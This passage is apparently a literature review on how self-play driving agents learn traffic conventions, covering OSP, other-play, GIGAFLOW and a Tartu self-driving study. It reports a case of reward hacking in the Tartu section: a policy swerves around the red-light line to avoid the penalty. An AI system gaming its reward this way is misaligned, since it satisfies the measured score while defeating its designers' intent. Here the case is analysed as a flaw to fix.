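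*Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) studies a similar way to choose an equilibrium. Some self-play programs, including one that plays the board game Stratego at master level, keep their policy close to a slowly changing reference policy. Earlier work had shown that in two-player zero-sum games, such training ends at the equilibrium nearest to the reference. Leal proposes starting the reference at the desired equilibrium and refining from there. In a zero-sum game, the choice of equilibrium makes no difference against a perfect opponent, which Leal confirmed on five small games. On a road it would make a large difference, but Leal's results don't extend to games in which both players can lose.

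### The theorem on basins of attraction

To explain why a few observations should help, Lerer and Peysakhovich analysed a simpler learning process. Two players take turns switching to the best reply to the other's current policy, until neither gains by changing. Where they end up depends on the policies they start with. The basin of attraction of a convention is the set of starting policies that lead to it. In this version, the recordings affect only the starting policy, by replacing its move in each recorded situation with the recorded move.

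According to the theorem, recordings taken from a convention never shrink its basin of attraction, and there is always at least one observation that enlarges it. The theorem holds if the process always converges and the game has strategic complements, meaning that if one player's policy moves closer to a convention, the other player's best reply doesn't move away from it. A policy moves closer when every change to it replaces some other move with the one the convention prescribes.

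Adding recorded moves to a starting policy leaves it at least as close to the convention as before. Because of strategic complements, one player's best reply to the altered policy is also at least as close as it would have been, and so is each later reply by either player. If the original start led to the convention, the altered one must lead there too. To show that the basin can grow, the proof starts with a policy outside it and changes the policy to match the convention in one situation at a time. The series ends at the convention itself, which lies inside the basin, so one of the changes must have moved the policy into the basin. Observing the conventional move in that situation makes the same change.

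The two-car game meets both conditions and illustrates the size of the effect. A policy in this game specifies whether a driver goes or waits when on the right and when on the left, so there are four possible policies. Without recordings, training reaches "right-hand car first" only if it starts from that policy. With one record of a right-hand driver going, two of the four starting policies lead to it. With a second record, of a left-hand driver waiting, all four do.

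The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the traffic game, which has ten agents instead of two and trains their neural networks in small steps. A neural network doesn't store a separate move for each situation that could simply be overwritten, so OSP keeps the recordings in the objective during training. Whether OSP works for more than two agents therefore has to be tested by experiment.

### Why 20 observations were enough

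In the traffic game, OSP learned the convention of the group its agent was about to join from 20 observations, two for each of the ten agents. The agent then scored nearly as well in that group as one trained with the group from the start. Behavioural cloning on the same 20 observations did not produce a competent driver.

Those 20 recordings cover too few situations for OSP to learn to drive from them. It learns to drive from the reward and needs the recordings only to choose between the left and right sides of the road.

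A rough calculation shows how quickly such a choice becomes clear. Suppose, using invented figures, that the right-hand policy gives a typical recorded move a probability of 60% and the left-hand policy gives it 30%. Each such move doubles the odds in favour of the right. Perhaps only half of the 20 observations distinguish between the policies, since a driver waiting on an empty stretch is little evidence for either, but those 10 still bring the odds to 1,024 to 1. OSP doesn't compute odds, but its log-likelihood term adds up the same evidence.

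A second experiment had many more conventions to choose from. A speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go there. There are at least 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, and pairs who had trained separately could not understand each other. But the number of observations needed doesn't grow in proportion, because hearing the symbol for one landmark leaves 342 possible codes, a second leaves 18, and a third leaves only one. Cloning was good enough for the speaker, which only has to learn three symbols, but failed badly for the listener, which must also learn to move. OSP taught the listener with relatively few observations.

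The third experiment was a Stag Hunt, in which one convention is better than the other but hard to discover. Two agents on a small grid can collect plants worth 1 point each or catch a stag worth 5 points to each of them, but only if they step on it together. Early in training the partner is rarely in the right place, so chasing the stag earns too little and both agents learn to gather plants. Ordinary self-play did not find joint hunting in any run, and the researchers had to change the rewards to produce partners who hunted. With a moderate number of observations of these partners, OSP often learned to hunt in the original game, and it scored higher than two agents that had trained together without recordings. Recordings could therefore help self-play learn a way of sharing the road that people have settled on, even if agents starting out in a simulator would almost never discover it themselves.

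Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, tried to reduce the number of observations further. OSP needs to know both what a driver did and the situation the driver was in, which may include a glance in the mirror that no camera records. Their method combines self-play and a few of these complete observations with recordings of actions alone, which are easier to collect. A second network, the adversary, learns to tell the trainee's actions from the recorded ones, and the trainee is rewarded for fooling it. Knowing how often each action occurs rules out many policies. With four equally common situations and two actions, there are 16 policies, but only six use each action half the time. The method still needed a few complete observations to learn which action belongs to which situation. In a speaker-and-listener game, it beat OSP when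 both had between two and four complete observations. If the recorded actions are too few to be representative, however, the adversary pushes the trainee towards the wrong convention. The researchers use a French driver in England as their example, but none of their three experiments involved driving.

How useful a small dataset is depends on how many separate choices must be learned from it. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, tested this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. They built human-like partners from more than 100,000 recorded two-player games and let the methods they compared learn from only 1,858. One method, a close relative of OSP that penalises self-play for straying from a cloned policy, averaged 12.8 points out of 25 with these partners. Training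 against a cloned partner averaged 19.4, or 22.6 when the clone was trained on the full set of games. The recorded players combine many conventions, so a method has to learn many choices from the data, whereas in the traffic game it had to learn only one.

Off-belief learning, which uses no human data, scored 21.0, the best result among methods that use little or none. It keeps agents from inventing private meanings for their moves, so they act on what a hint literally shows. This suits Hanabi, where much of the information is in the hint itself. It is less promising for choosing a side of the road, because drivers need an arbitrary convention for that.

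### Do drivers follow one settled convention?

In all three of Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments, the newcomer joined a group of trained programs. Those programs had already settled into an equilibrium, as the method assumes, but a group of people may not have.

The best evidence that they have comes from Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020), in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*. They used a drone to film a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada, and compared 25 models of how turning drivers choose between moves such as waiting and going. In some models, drivers look only at their own payoffs, and in others, some drivers respond to people who do. The best fit came from a Nash equilibrium with errors, in which drivers mostly choose the equilibrium move and are less likely to make a mistake the more it would lower their payoff. But this intersection had traffic lights,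 which do much to coordinate drivers. The result also depends on payoffs that the researchers chose, with fixed weights for progress, distance from other vehicles and respect for pedestrians.

People seem much less settled on a convention in an experiment without lights or an established rule. In *A Socially Aware Reinforcement Learning Agent for The Single Track Road Problem* (Shapira and Azaria, 2021), 446 people recruited online each played a game in which two vehicles meet on a road wide enough for one. A player loses 100 points for a crash, earns 30 for arriving, and loses 1 for each step. The game has one equilibrium in which the first vehicle keeps going and the second moves aside, and another in which they swap roles. Most participants followed neither strategy. However, each played only once, so they had no chance to develop a convention. The result is therefore better evidence about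 unfamiliar situations than about a crossing that people use every day.

Shapira and Azaria also trained a program against a model of human behaviour built from a small set of these games. The model predicted that the program would average 14.5 points, but it averaged −5.3 with real people. A program that gave 87% of the weight to the human's score and 13% to its own did far better, averaging 15.9, and the people who played with it averaged 17.1. Their explanation is that when people depart from the model, they usually do so in their own interest, and a program that values the human's score is better prepared for this. This method needs data that fully describe how people behave, which is much harder than using data to choose between two equilibria.

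Even experienced drivers may get stuck. *Confident but incomplete*, a study of drivers' gaze at T-intersections, cites earlier findings that drivers in complex deadlocks often prefer someone else to go first. Their behaviour also suggests that they may misread the situation. If so, there may be no convention in the recordings for OSP to find.

Several conventions may also exist side by side, as the inconsistent readings of right-of-way rules that Tiwari and colleagues describe suggest. Suppose half of the recorded right-hand drivers go first and the other half wait. The policy with the highest log-likelihood then goes half the time, which would cause constant collisions. The reward pushes the agents away from this policy and towards one convention or the other, but the recordings no longer determine which.

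One response is to find out during the encounter what the other driver will do. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) trained agents with a mixture of partners, some of whom knew one convention and others several, and the agents learned to test a partner before settling on a convention. In a matching game of 20 rounds, they tried alternatives for three to six rounds with a partner who would not switch, while agents trained with most other methods gave in within three. When some conventions were worth more than others, this testing lowered their scores by up to 5% with rigid partners and raised them by 10% to 50% with adaptable ones. In one task, several rival methods almost always failed with adaptable partners because each side kept waiting for the other to commit, as drivers do in a deadlock. A car can test another driver by creeping forward, but it has only a few seconds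 to do so.

OSP also assumes that nobody gains by not cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich leave partly conflicting interests to future work, but the two-car game already has such a conflict over who goes first. In the single-track game, the formula that set the program's weights implies a correlation of about 0.74 between the two players' scores, so their interests were largely but not fully aligned. The conflict is probably not a serious problem where a firm convention exists, because taking someone else's turn risks a collision, but it matters more where the convention is loose and a driver can gain a place by pushing in.

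### Coordinating with strangers without data

If recordings are hard to get, a designer might look for a policy that works with any sensible stranger. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to do this and illustrates it with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but a stranger who trained separately will probably have settled on a different one. Two people who pick at random among the nine match one time in nine, so they average 0.11 points. If both choose the tenth lever, they score 0.9, and they can both single it out because it is the only one with a different value.

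Other-play finds such choices using the symmetries of the game, which are relabellings that change nothing important. Swapping any two of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the tenth is not. The method seeks the policy that maximises the average of *J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂)), where *J* is the shared reward and *φ* is a randomly chosen symmetry. In practice, each agent sees its own randomly relabelled version of the game in every training episode. A private agreement such as "always the third lever" is then useless, because the partner's third lever may be a different one.

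This works well among programs. In the card game Hanabi, where swapping the cards' colours doesn't change the game, one self-play method scored 24.0 with its training partner but only 2.5 with separately trained copies. Adding other-play raised the score with separately trained copies to 15.3. In a trial with 20 members of a board game club, people averaged 15.8 points with the best other-play program and 9.2 with a leading self-play program. With Dizdarević and colleagues' human-like partners, which play by the conventions of an online community, other-play scored 13.9, better than plain self-play's 10.2 but well below the best methods.

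For driving, the important symmetry is the mirror image, which turns a country that drives on the left into one that drives on the right. Hu and colleagues mention the choice of side as one that agents have no good way to settle. If the mirror image is on the list of symmetries, an agent that keeps right will meet partners that keep left in half of its training episodes, so training discourages it from committing to either side. In the two-car game, the method would leave each driver going less than 2% of the time. If the designer takes the mirror image off the list, nothing discourages the agents from choosing a side, but they choose it as arbitrarily as in ordinary self-play. Either way, training contains no information about which side people use.

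Other-play might still discover part of what drivers do at a four-way stop. Agents could agree on "first to arrive goes first" without data, because swapping left and right doesn't change the rule. They could not agree this way on the right-hand tie-break for simultaneous arrivals, because the swap turns it into a left-hand one. Sriraman and colleagues object more broadly that people often ignore the choice that stands out and settle on conventions from their shared history.

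Other-play also depends on the stranger having used it. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) trained agents with 11 competent versions of other-play that differed in programming details, then paired them in a cooperative card game. Agents from different versions scored 4.85 on average, nearly the same as the 4.89 for separately trained agents from a single version. Companies could therefore write their own code and still coordinate if they all agreed to use other-play, but human drivers have made no such agreement.

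## GIGAFLOW: driving learned without human data

The cars in Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game picked a side of the road by chance, and a newcomer needed a few recorded moves to learn which one. Two other projects suggest that self-play can do better, because their simulated cars learned to drive much as people do on real roads without ever seeing a person drive. GIGAFLOW, the larger project, is the strongest evidence so far that self-driving cars don't need human driving data.

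### Road rules that emerged in 2020

In *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (2020), Pal, Philion and colleagues asked whether engineers need to program traffic rules. Their simulated cars earned 1 point for reaching a destination and lost 1 for hitting something or leaving the road. Smaller penalties encouraged them to drive fast and smoothly. The reward had no term for lanes, traffic lights or priority. All the cars shared one policy and sensed their surroundings with a simulated laser scanner that reached 50 metres.

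Seven familiar behaviours emerged. The cars stopped at signals, kept to lanes, mostly left intersections in the order they arrived, sorted themselves by speed on highways, kept a safe distance, slowed down near crosswalks and signalled their heading to the car behind.

The rules emerged most clearly when roads were crowded and sensors unreliable. A car alone at an intersection had no need to follow the signal, but violations became rarer as the researchers added cars. They also became rarer when the researchers randomly deleted some of the scanner's readings. A car that detects everything around it can drive through a gap in traffic on any signal, but one that misses half of its surroundings does better to rely on a signal that the other cars also follow. The cars also kept to lanes more consistently with 25% or 50% of the readings missing, though at 75% they no longer learned well.

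The signal was one of three numbers, 0, 0.5 or 1, and a car that ignored it was penalized only if it crashed. The cars in each training run had to agree on which number meant stop. Because this code was arbitrary, Pal and colleagues had to interpret it separately for each policy when they drew their charts. They watched the trained policy drive, then matched the three numbers to red, yellow and green in whichever order fitted its behaviour. Through self-play, the cars learned that they did better when a shared signal decided who went, but they could not learn that red means stop. If a car from a run where 0 meant stop joined cars for which 0 meant go, it would enter the intersection just when the cross traffic did.

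On the highway, the faster simulated cars settled on the right, although in countries that drive on the right, slower traffic normally keeps right. Safe following distance depends less on convention because it is mostly determined by the physics of braking. Without human examples to copy, the simulated cars kept a safe distance about 98.5% of the time, compared with 99.6% for human drivers.

In the result closest to a four-way stop, the car that reached the intersection first also left first about 85% of the time. This is weak evidence for a learned priority rule, because the intersection had traffic signals and a car that arrives well ahead of another will usually leave first even if neither follows any rule.

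### 1.6 billion kilometres of practice

GIGAFLOW is a simulator built at Apple for self-play on a far larger scale. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues used it to train a policy on 1.6 billion km of driving, or about 9,500 years. The simulator runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. A full training run takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and costs under $5 per million km, or less than about $8,000 in total.

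The roads come from eight maps made for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The maps contain 136 km of road in total, and the researchers stretched, skewed and mirrored them to make 128 variants. In each world, the road users start at random places and must reach random destinations. One neural network controls all of them, from pedestrians to trucks.

Each agent observes its own speed and size, its distance from the centre of its lane and its angle to the lane's direction. It also observes the road edges, nearby stop lines and traffic lights, and a coarse map that includes lane directions and the distance to its goal. It observes the position, heading, speed and size of the 20 nearest road users, but not where they are going or how they weigh risks. The listed observations don't include indicator lights or hand gestures.

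The reward adds up several terms, most of them with a weight *w* that each agent draws at random at the start of an episode. These are the main ones:

| Term | What the agent gains or loses | Range of *w* |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Gains 1 for each waypoint and for the destination | Fixed |
| Collision | Loses *w* plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | Loses *w* | 0 to 3 |
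| Red light | Loses *w* for crossing the stop line on red | 0 to 1 |
| Lane direction | Loses points while driving against the lane's direction | 0.00025 to 0.025 |
| Lane centre | Gains a little near the centre of the lane and loses further out | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Comfort | Loses *w* for each limit on acceleration or jerk that it exceeds | 0 to 0.1 |

Agents also get a small bonus for moving along the lane at more than walking pace and a small penalty for reversing. They get a tiny penalty for each moment they are moving but none while standing still, which makes them more willing to wait at lights and intersections.

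The random weights produce very different drivers. One weight scales the penalty for driving against the lane's direction, and a second sets how steeply that penalty grows with speed. With both weights at their highest, an agent going the wrong way at 10 metres per second loses about 0.28 points a second, so in four seconds it loses more than it gains by reaching its destination. With both at their lowest, the loss is about a thousand times smaller, and the agent may drive into oncoming traffic to save time. Others run red lights or receive little penalty for collisions. Each agent knows only its own weights, so it can't tell in advance whether the car ahead is cautious or reckless.

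Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also made some agents erratic. Up to 5% occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake hard for no reason. They wanted to train a defensive driver that stays safe even when others don't cooperate.

### Results on three benchmarks

The researchers tested the finished policy on three benchmarks without further training. It beat the best earlier result on each, although the earlier systems had been trained or designed for that benchmark.

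| Benchmark | How the other vehicles drive | GIGAFLOW | Best earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Scripted, with staged incidents | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | Scripted, from recorded starting positions | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | Recorded routes at scripted speeds | 99.16 | 94.3 |

The CARLA benchmark sends a car along routes of 1 to 3 km, with incidents such as a pedestrian darting into the road. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with each infraction. Running a red light lowers the score nearly as much as hitting another vehicle. GIGAFLOW scored 93, 99 and 92 on three sets of routes. The next-best system, a hand-designed driver with access to every vehicle's exact position, scored 90, 92 and 83 in the researchers' own runs. A third of GIGAFLOW's infractions were gridlocks caused by CARLA's own traffic.

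The other two benchmarks use scenes of 8 to 14 seconds from recordings of real traffic. In nuPlan's 1,118 scenes, the policy had 15 collisions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each and blamed none on the policy. In nine of them, faulty data had placed another road user inside the car. In Waymax's 44,097 scenes, the policy had 187 collisions, and they judged five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. It also drove 7% farther than the recorded human drivers, so it didn't avoid collisions by standing still.

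The paper's abstract is only partly right to describe the tests on recorded scenes as driving "amidst human drivers", because in both benchmarks a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controls the speed of the other cars. It makes a car accelerate towards its preferred speed, or slow down if something is in its path. In Waymax these cars follow the routes that people took, but the formula determines when they move.

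That matters at an intersection, where a convention determines who moves first. If the policy pulls out when a human driver would have expected to go, the human might keep going or stop and honk, but an IDM car brakes once the policy's car is in its path. A policy that takes other drivers' turns may therefore score well on the test. The test also can't reproduce the Google car's problem in 2009, because the IDM cars don't inch forward to claim a turn.

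A more recent result also suggests that such benchmarks are a poor measure of how well a car negotiates with others. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy trained among recorded and IDM cars with versions that also trained with up to ten copies of themselves. Across six tests, self-play gave no consistent advantage. If the tests had depended heavily on negotiation between drivers, practice with reactive partners should have helped more.

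### How human is the driving?

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge measures how realistically models simulate traffic. A model receives 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and simulates the next 8 seconds many times. The score is higher if what actually happened was likely according to the simulations. GIGAFLOW scored 0.619 without training on any human driving. The best model trained on human data in the comparison scored 0.659, and the recorded traffic scores 0.722.

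The gap between these scores is larger than it looks, because a policy in which nobody ever moves already scores 0.501. GIGAFLOW covers only a little more than half the distance from that score to the score for recorded traffic. It came close to the recordings on avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but it scored 0.26 against their 0.56 on the likelihood of its speeds. The researchers also controlled the pedestrians with a simple script for this test. No part of the score measures which of two drivers gives way.

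*SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) raised the score for self-play without human recordings to 0.631 by training vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians together, with different physics and rewards for each. When all three shared the same physics, rewards and policy components, the score fell to 0.604. The gain therefore came from describing the road users more accurately, and that description included assumptions about how people behave. For example, the pedestrians' reward favours pavements, crosswalks and normal walking speeds.

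In self-play with every car set to drive cautiously, the GIGAFLOW policy averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with averages of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km in the US and one crash per 24,800 km for ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco.

However, every other car in that test was running the same policy. The 3 million km figure shows that the policy coordinates very well with copies of itself but, as in the two-car game, not whether it would coordinate with people.

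### Stop signs and crossings without lights

The paper is inconsistent about stop signs. The main text lists penalties for running "red lights or stop signs", but the detailed reward definition penalizes crossing a stop line only at a red light. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, noticed the conflict while trying to reproduce the system. Their policies scored lower than the original.

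In CARLA, GIGAFLOW committed almost no stop-sign violations. A penalty for red lights alone would give a car no reason to stop at a stop sign when the intersection is empty, so the reward probably covered stop signs too. Alternatively, the test software may have presented stop signs to the policy as red lights.

The agents often practised at crossings without working lights. In 20% of episodes the researchers switched off every traffic light, and in the rest they removed 20% of the groups of lights, such as all those at one intersection. If these draws were independent, about 36% of the intersections that normally have lights had none. The researchers randomised the timing of each light separately, so cars on crossing roads could presumably both have a green light and would still have to watch each other.

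Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that the agents learned to handle congested roundabouts and uncontrolled intersections and to resolve occasional gridlocks. In one test, road closures forced three streams of traffic to merge into one without traffic lights. Early in training, only cars turning right got through, but by the end all the cars got through reliably. The test recorded whether each car got through, not which one gave way. The researchers report no figures on whether the car on the right or the first to arrive tends to go first.

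In any case, the policy could not fully follow the usual first-come, first-served rule at a four-way stop, because it has no memory and acts only on what it observes at that moment. When four cars are stopped at their lines, it has no record of which arrived first. It has to use something visible, such as which car is already moving or where each one stands, and any convention based on position could differ from the local one.

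### Where the conventions came from

The policy drives on the correct side of the road in both Boston and Singapore, although traffic in Singapore keeps left. It can do this because the map includes the direction of every lane and the reward penalises driving against it. Mirroring the maps gave it practice with traffic on either side. The agents in Lerer and Peysakhovich's game had neither lane directions nor such a penalty, so chance determined which side they drove on.

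The later paper *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) says that left-hand driving emerged in its self-play system "without explicit supervision". The policy did have to learn to drive in left-hand traffic, but each map fixes the side of the road and encodes it in the lane geometry, so the policy only has to read it from there.

Red lights are another example. In Pal and colleagues' simulation, the cars had to agree on what each signal meant, and the agreement differed between runs. GIGAFLOW penalizes cars for running red lights, so cars in every run should learn that red means stop. The researchers also limited red lights to 10 seconds during training, because agents that value early rewards more than late ones might otherwise learn to run them.

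On this reading, the designers supplied the conventions through the maps and the reward, which contain a great deal of human knowledge about traffic, although they used no recordings of human driving. This matters because a map and a few penalties are much cheaper than a fleet of cars collecting data. It also means that GIGAFLOW doesn't contradict Lerer and Peysakhovich, because self-play still needed outside information to select the human convention, and engineers could write that information down.

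TerraZero goes further, penalising a car that doesn't slow down enough, for long enough, at a stop sign. With such rules and more varied traffic, it scored 94.19 on nuPlan, slightly above GIGAFLOW's 93.8. Written rules work less well for customs that vary between neighbourhoods or that nobody has described precisely.

### Can varied partners replace human data?

The other reading is that a robust enough driver doesn't need to know the local convention. In the two-car game, even a 5% chance that the other car will go makes waiting the better choice, so blindly following a convention is a bad strategy if a few drivers break it. On a real road, it's better to creep forward and go only if the other car is yielding.

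Training with reckless and erratic partners rewards a policy for responding to what other drivers do. In one GIGAFLOW test, the policy had to turn left across the path of an oncoming car that the researchers had scripted either to keep going or to yield. The policy turned only when the other car yielded. Such a policy could cope with either convention because it doesn't have to predict the other driver's behavior from a rule.

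The approach is least convincing when both drivers hesitate. If the policy and the other driver are each waiting for a sign from the other, one of them has to break the tie. The agents in GIGAFLOW managed this among themselves, but they all used the same network. The lay summary of *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* describes the policy as learning among "different versions of itself". The versions differ in size and in the weight they give to collisions or lanes, but they may all break ties the same way.

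Suppose that shared habit is "left-hand car first". In a town with the opposite rule, every driver on the left would seem unusually timid and every driver on the right unusually aggressive. The policy encountered timid and aggressive drivers in training, so it would probably avoid most crashes. But nothing in training linked aggression to the right-hand side, so the policy might keep hesitating or starting at the wrong moment. The mirrored maps don't prevent such a habit, because all the agents in a world see the same mirrored map, whereas in other-play they would see separate versions.

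Wu and colleagues addressed part of this problem by adding scripted cars with cautious, normal and assertive styles, some of which change style during an episode. They wanted to avoid the "perfectly symmetric equilibria" that can arise when a policy trains only against itself. The scripted cars do break the symmetry, but they drive as an engineer imagined drivers would, following the same kind of formula as the cars in the benchmarks.

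The evidence suggests that the designers supplied the conventions for lane direction and red lights. At uncontrolled crossings, neither the map nor the reward specifies who goes first, so the case for training without human data depends entirely on the policy's robustness. A simple test would be to train several GIGAFLOW policies separately and have them meet at such a crossing. If they coordinated badly with one another, we would have little reason to expect them to do better with people. The paper reports no such test, and none with live human drivers.

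Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only in simulation and largely left out perception, the step from camera images to a list of objects. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) has since extended self-play to images and adapted the resulting driver to real-world recordings. The GIGAFLOW researchers also suggest combining self-play with recorded human driving. One of them, Eugene Vinitsky, later did so with Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026).

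## A self-play driver trained on the map of Tartu

The GIGAFLOW researchers give no figures on which car goes first when two meet at a crossing. Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu in Estonia counted this for a similar system. They trained self-play policies on a detailed map of Tartu, where they hope to put one in a real car. These policies drove much worse overall than GIGAFLOW's, but the tests show more about which priority rules policies learn through self-play.

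### Training on one city's streets

The map has 436 km of lanes. It includes small residential crossings where drivers yield to the right, as well as roundabouts and large intersections with up to 16 incoming lanes. Each training episode lasts 20 to 40 seconds. In each one, 32 vehicles start at random places in an area of 200 by 200 metres. Other vehicles stand at the roadside, and pedestrians cross along fixed paths. All traffic lights are off in half the episodes.

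The reward closely follows GIGAFLOW's. It does not penalize a car for failing to stop at a stop sign. The map stores stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line, and yield signs are much more common in Tartu, so the researchers treated every such line as a yield line. They wanted a car to stop there only if it had to let another vehicle pass.

However, the reward didn't penalise failing to yield either. A car that pulled out in front of traffic on the main road lost points only if it crashed or exceeded the comfort limits on acceleration. The policy therefore had to learn on its own what the line was for, much as Pal and colleagues' cars had to learn the use of a traffic signal.

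Sisask and colleagues trained two small neural networks, each about a tenth of the size of GIGAFLOW's. One is a Deep Sets model with a memory, and the other is a Transformer that acts only on its current observation. Both trained for 8 to 10 days on a single graphics processor. The Deep Sets model gathered 630 years of driving experience and the slower Transformer 57 years, compared with GIGAFLOW's 9,500 years.

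### Why the scores fell short of GIGAFLOW's

Sisask and colleagues used two of GIGAFLOW's three benchmarks. The first three rows of the table are sets of routes in CARLA.

| Test | Deep Sets | Transformer | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA testing routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA LAV routes | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA Longest6 routes | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax | 93.61 | 96.35 | 99.16 |

In CARLA, the policies strayed from the route in 45% of scenarios, often because stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint. They got stuck in 17%, sometimes halfway round a tight turn that they had room to finish. Sisask and colleagues suspect that such turns were new to policies trained only on the Tartu map, whereas GIGAFLOW was trained on CARLA's own maps.

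Unfamiliar maps can't explain the whole gap, because the streets in Waymax were new to GIGAFLOW too. The Transformer collided in 2.20% of Waymax scenes, about five times GIGAFLOW's rate of 0.43%. In 45% of the 56 failures the researchers examined, the car had misjudged the space beside it. It drove into the road edge, swung its rear end into the edge or left too little room when passing another vehicle. These are weaknesses in basic car control, so they aren't evidence about conventions. More training would probably reduce them. It is less clear that a larger network would, because size made little difference in preliminary experiments.

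Infractions lowered the CARLA scores further. On the testing routes, the Transformer completed 84% of the distance and the Deep Sets model 56%. They scored about the same because the Transformer committed more infractions, especially at red lights and stop signs.

### Stop signs and red lights

To find out why stop-sign violations were so common, Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 of them. In 62%, there was no other vehicle at the intersection, or none that the car had to respond to, such as one approaching from the right while the car turned right. In 24%, the car stopped to let another vehicle pass, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, or about 16 cases, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

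Most of these violations follow from the reward. Driving past a stop sign without stopping is illegal even at an empty intersection, but the researchers had chosen to treat the line as a yield sign, where this is allowed. GIGAFLOW, which probably did penalise stop-sign violations, committed almost none, so self-play can produce cars that stop at signs when the reward penalises them for not stopping.

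The researchers reviewed only violations, not the occasions when the car stopped in the right place, so the 14% is not the chance that the policy fails to give way at a stop sign.

The policy lost points for running red lights, but it learned a way to avoid the penalty. The simulator draws a red light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the intersection, but not across the oncoming lane. A car can therefore swing into the oncoming lane, pass the end of the line and return to its own side without being penalised for the red light. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations and found this manoeuvre in about 16% of them. It is an example of reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend.

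The reward includes a penalty for driving against the direction of the lane, but it is too small to prevent this. With the weights the researchers used in their tests, a car loses 0.25 points for each second it drives straight against the lane and 1 point for crossing the red line. Two seconds on the wrong side therefore loses the car half as many points as crossing the line. The researchers propose an extra penalty for driving through the intersection while the light is red.

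In the other 84%, the car had already crossed the line when the light turned red. The Tartu simulator allows this, but CARLA counts a violation if the car isn't yet fully inside the intersection. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also attributed 16% of GIGAFLOW's infractions to CARLA's "fuzzy" tests for stop signs and red lights. Still, GIGAFLOW ran very few red lights. Sisask and colleagues believe its reward was very similar to theirs, and they can't explain the difference.

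### Who gives way at a side road

The most direct evidence on priority comes from 63 scenarios that the researchers built on the map of Tartu. In each, one car approached an intersection or roundabout on the main road and another approached on a side road with a stop line. The Transformer drove both cars. From their starting positions, the cars would collide if both kept a constant speed, so one had to give way.

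There were no collisions. The car on the side road, which should have yielded, did so in only 41% of the scenarios. In the other 59%, the car on the main road let it go first.

The researchers then hid the stop lines from the policy and ran all 63 scenarios again. The outcome changed in only one, where the side-road car went first with the line visible but gave way with it hidden, which is the opposite of how a stop line should affect a driver.

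So the policy had learned to avoid the other car without learning that the main road has priority. If a coin toss had decided who yielded in each scenario, a split at least as uneven as 59 to 41 would occur about one time in five. But if the cars had been choosing at random, 62 outcomes would have been unlikely to stay the same when the lines were hidden. Something else in the scene, such as the cars' speeds or the shape of the road, must have determined who went first, though Sisask and colleagues don't identify it.

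This may be because the simulated cars see too well. Pal and colleagues' cars also ignored signals more often when their sensors worked well. The Tartu policy receives the exact position and speed of up to 63 nearby objects, including any behind a wall, so it can avoid a car on the main road without information about which road has priority. A driver on a real side road may see a car on the main road only at the last moment, and relies on the rule that side-road traffic waits. Sisask and colleagues plan to add hidden objects and detection errors for safety, and this could also make the stop line more useful to the policy.

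*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) describes a similar gap between avoiding collisions and following rules. In a dense crossing, its policy waited for the other vehicles to pass and then reached its goal, while a baseline policy drove into the traffic and crashed. But the successful policy doesn't necessarily obey right-of-way rules, which the paper lists as a limitation.

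Sisask and colleagues set out to compare their policy with human driving, but they judged it against the traffic code. They didn't measure how often drivers in Tartu yield at these side roads. Some drivers on the main road do wave others out, though presumably in fewer than 59% of encounters.

### Did the cars learn to yield to the right?

The study doesn't answer this question. The policy practised at Tartu's right-hand-rule crossings, but the researchers report no test of who gave way there. They also don't say which car was on the right in the 63 side-road scenarios, so those results don't answer it either.

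Self-play might tend to find the right-hand rule in a city like Tartu, because real streets are less symmetrical than the two-car game. Suppose two cars driving on the right-hand side of the road enter a crossing at the same moment, both going straight. The car on the right reaches the point where their paths cross almost at once, while the other must first cross one more lane, which takes about half a second at 20 km/h if the lane is 3 metres wide. That small lead could make it natural for the right-hand car to go first. On a map with left-hand traffic, the car on the left would have the lead.

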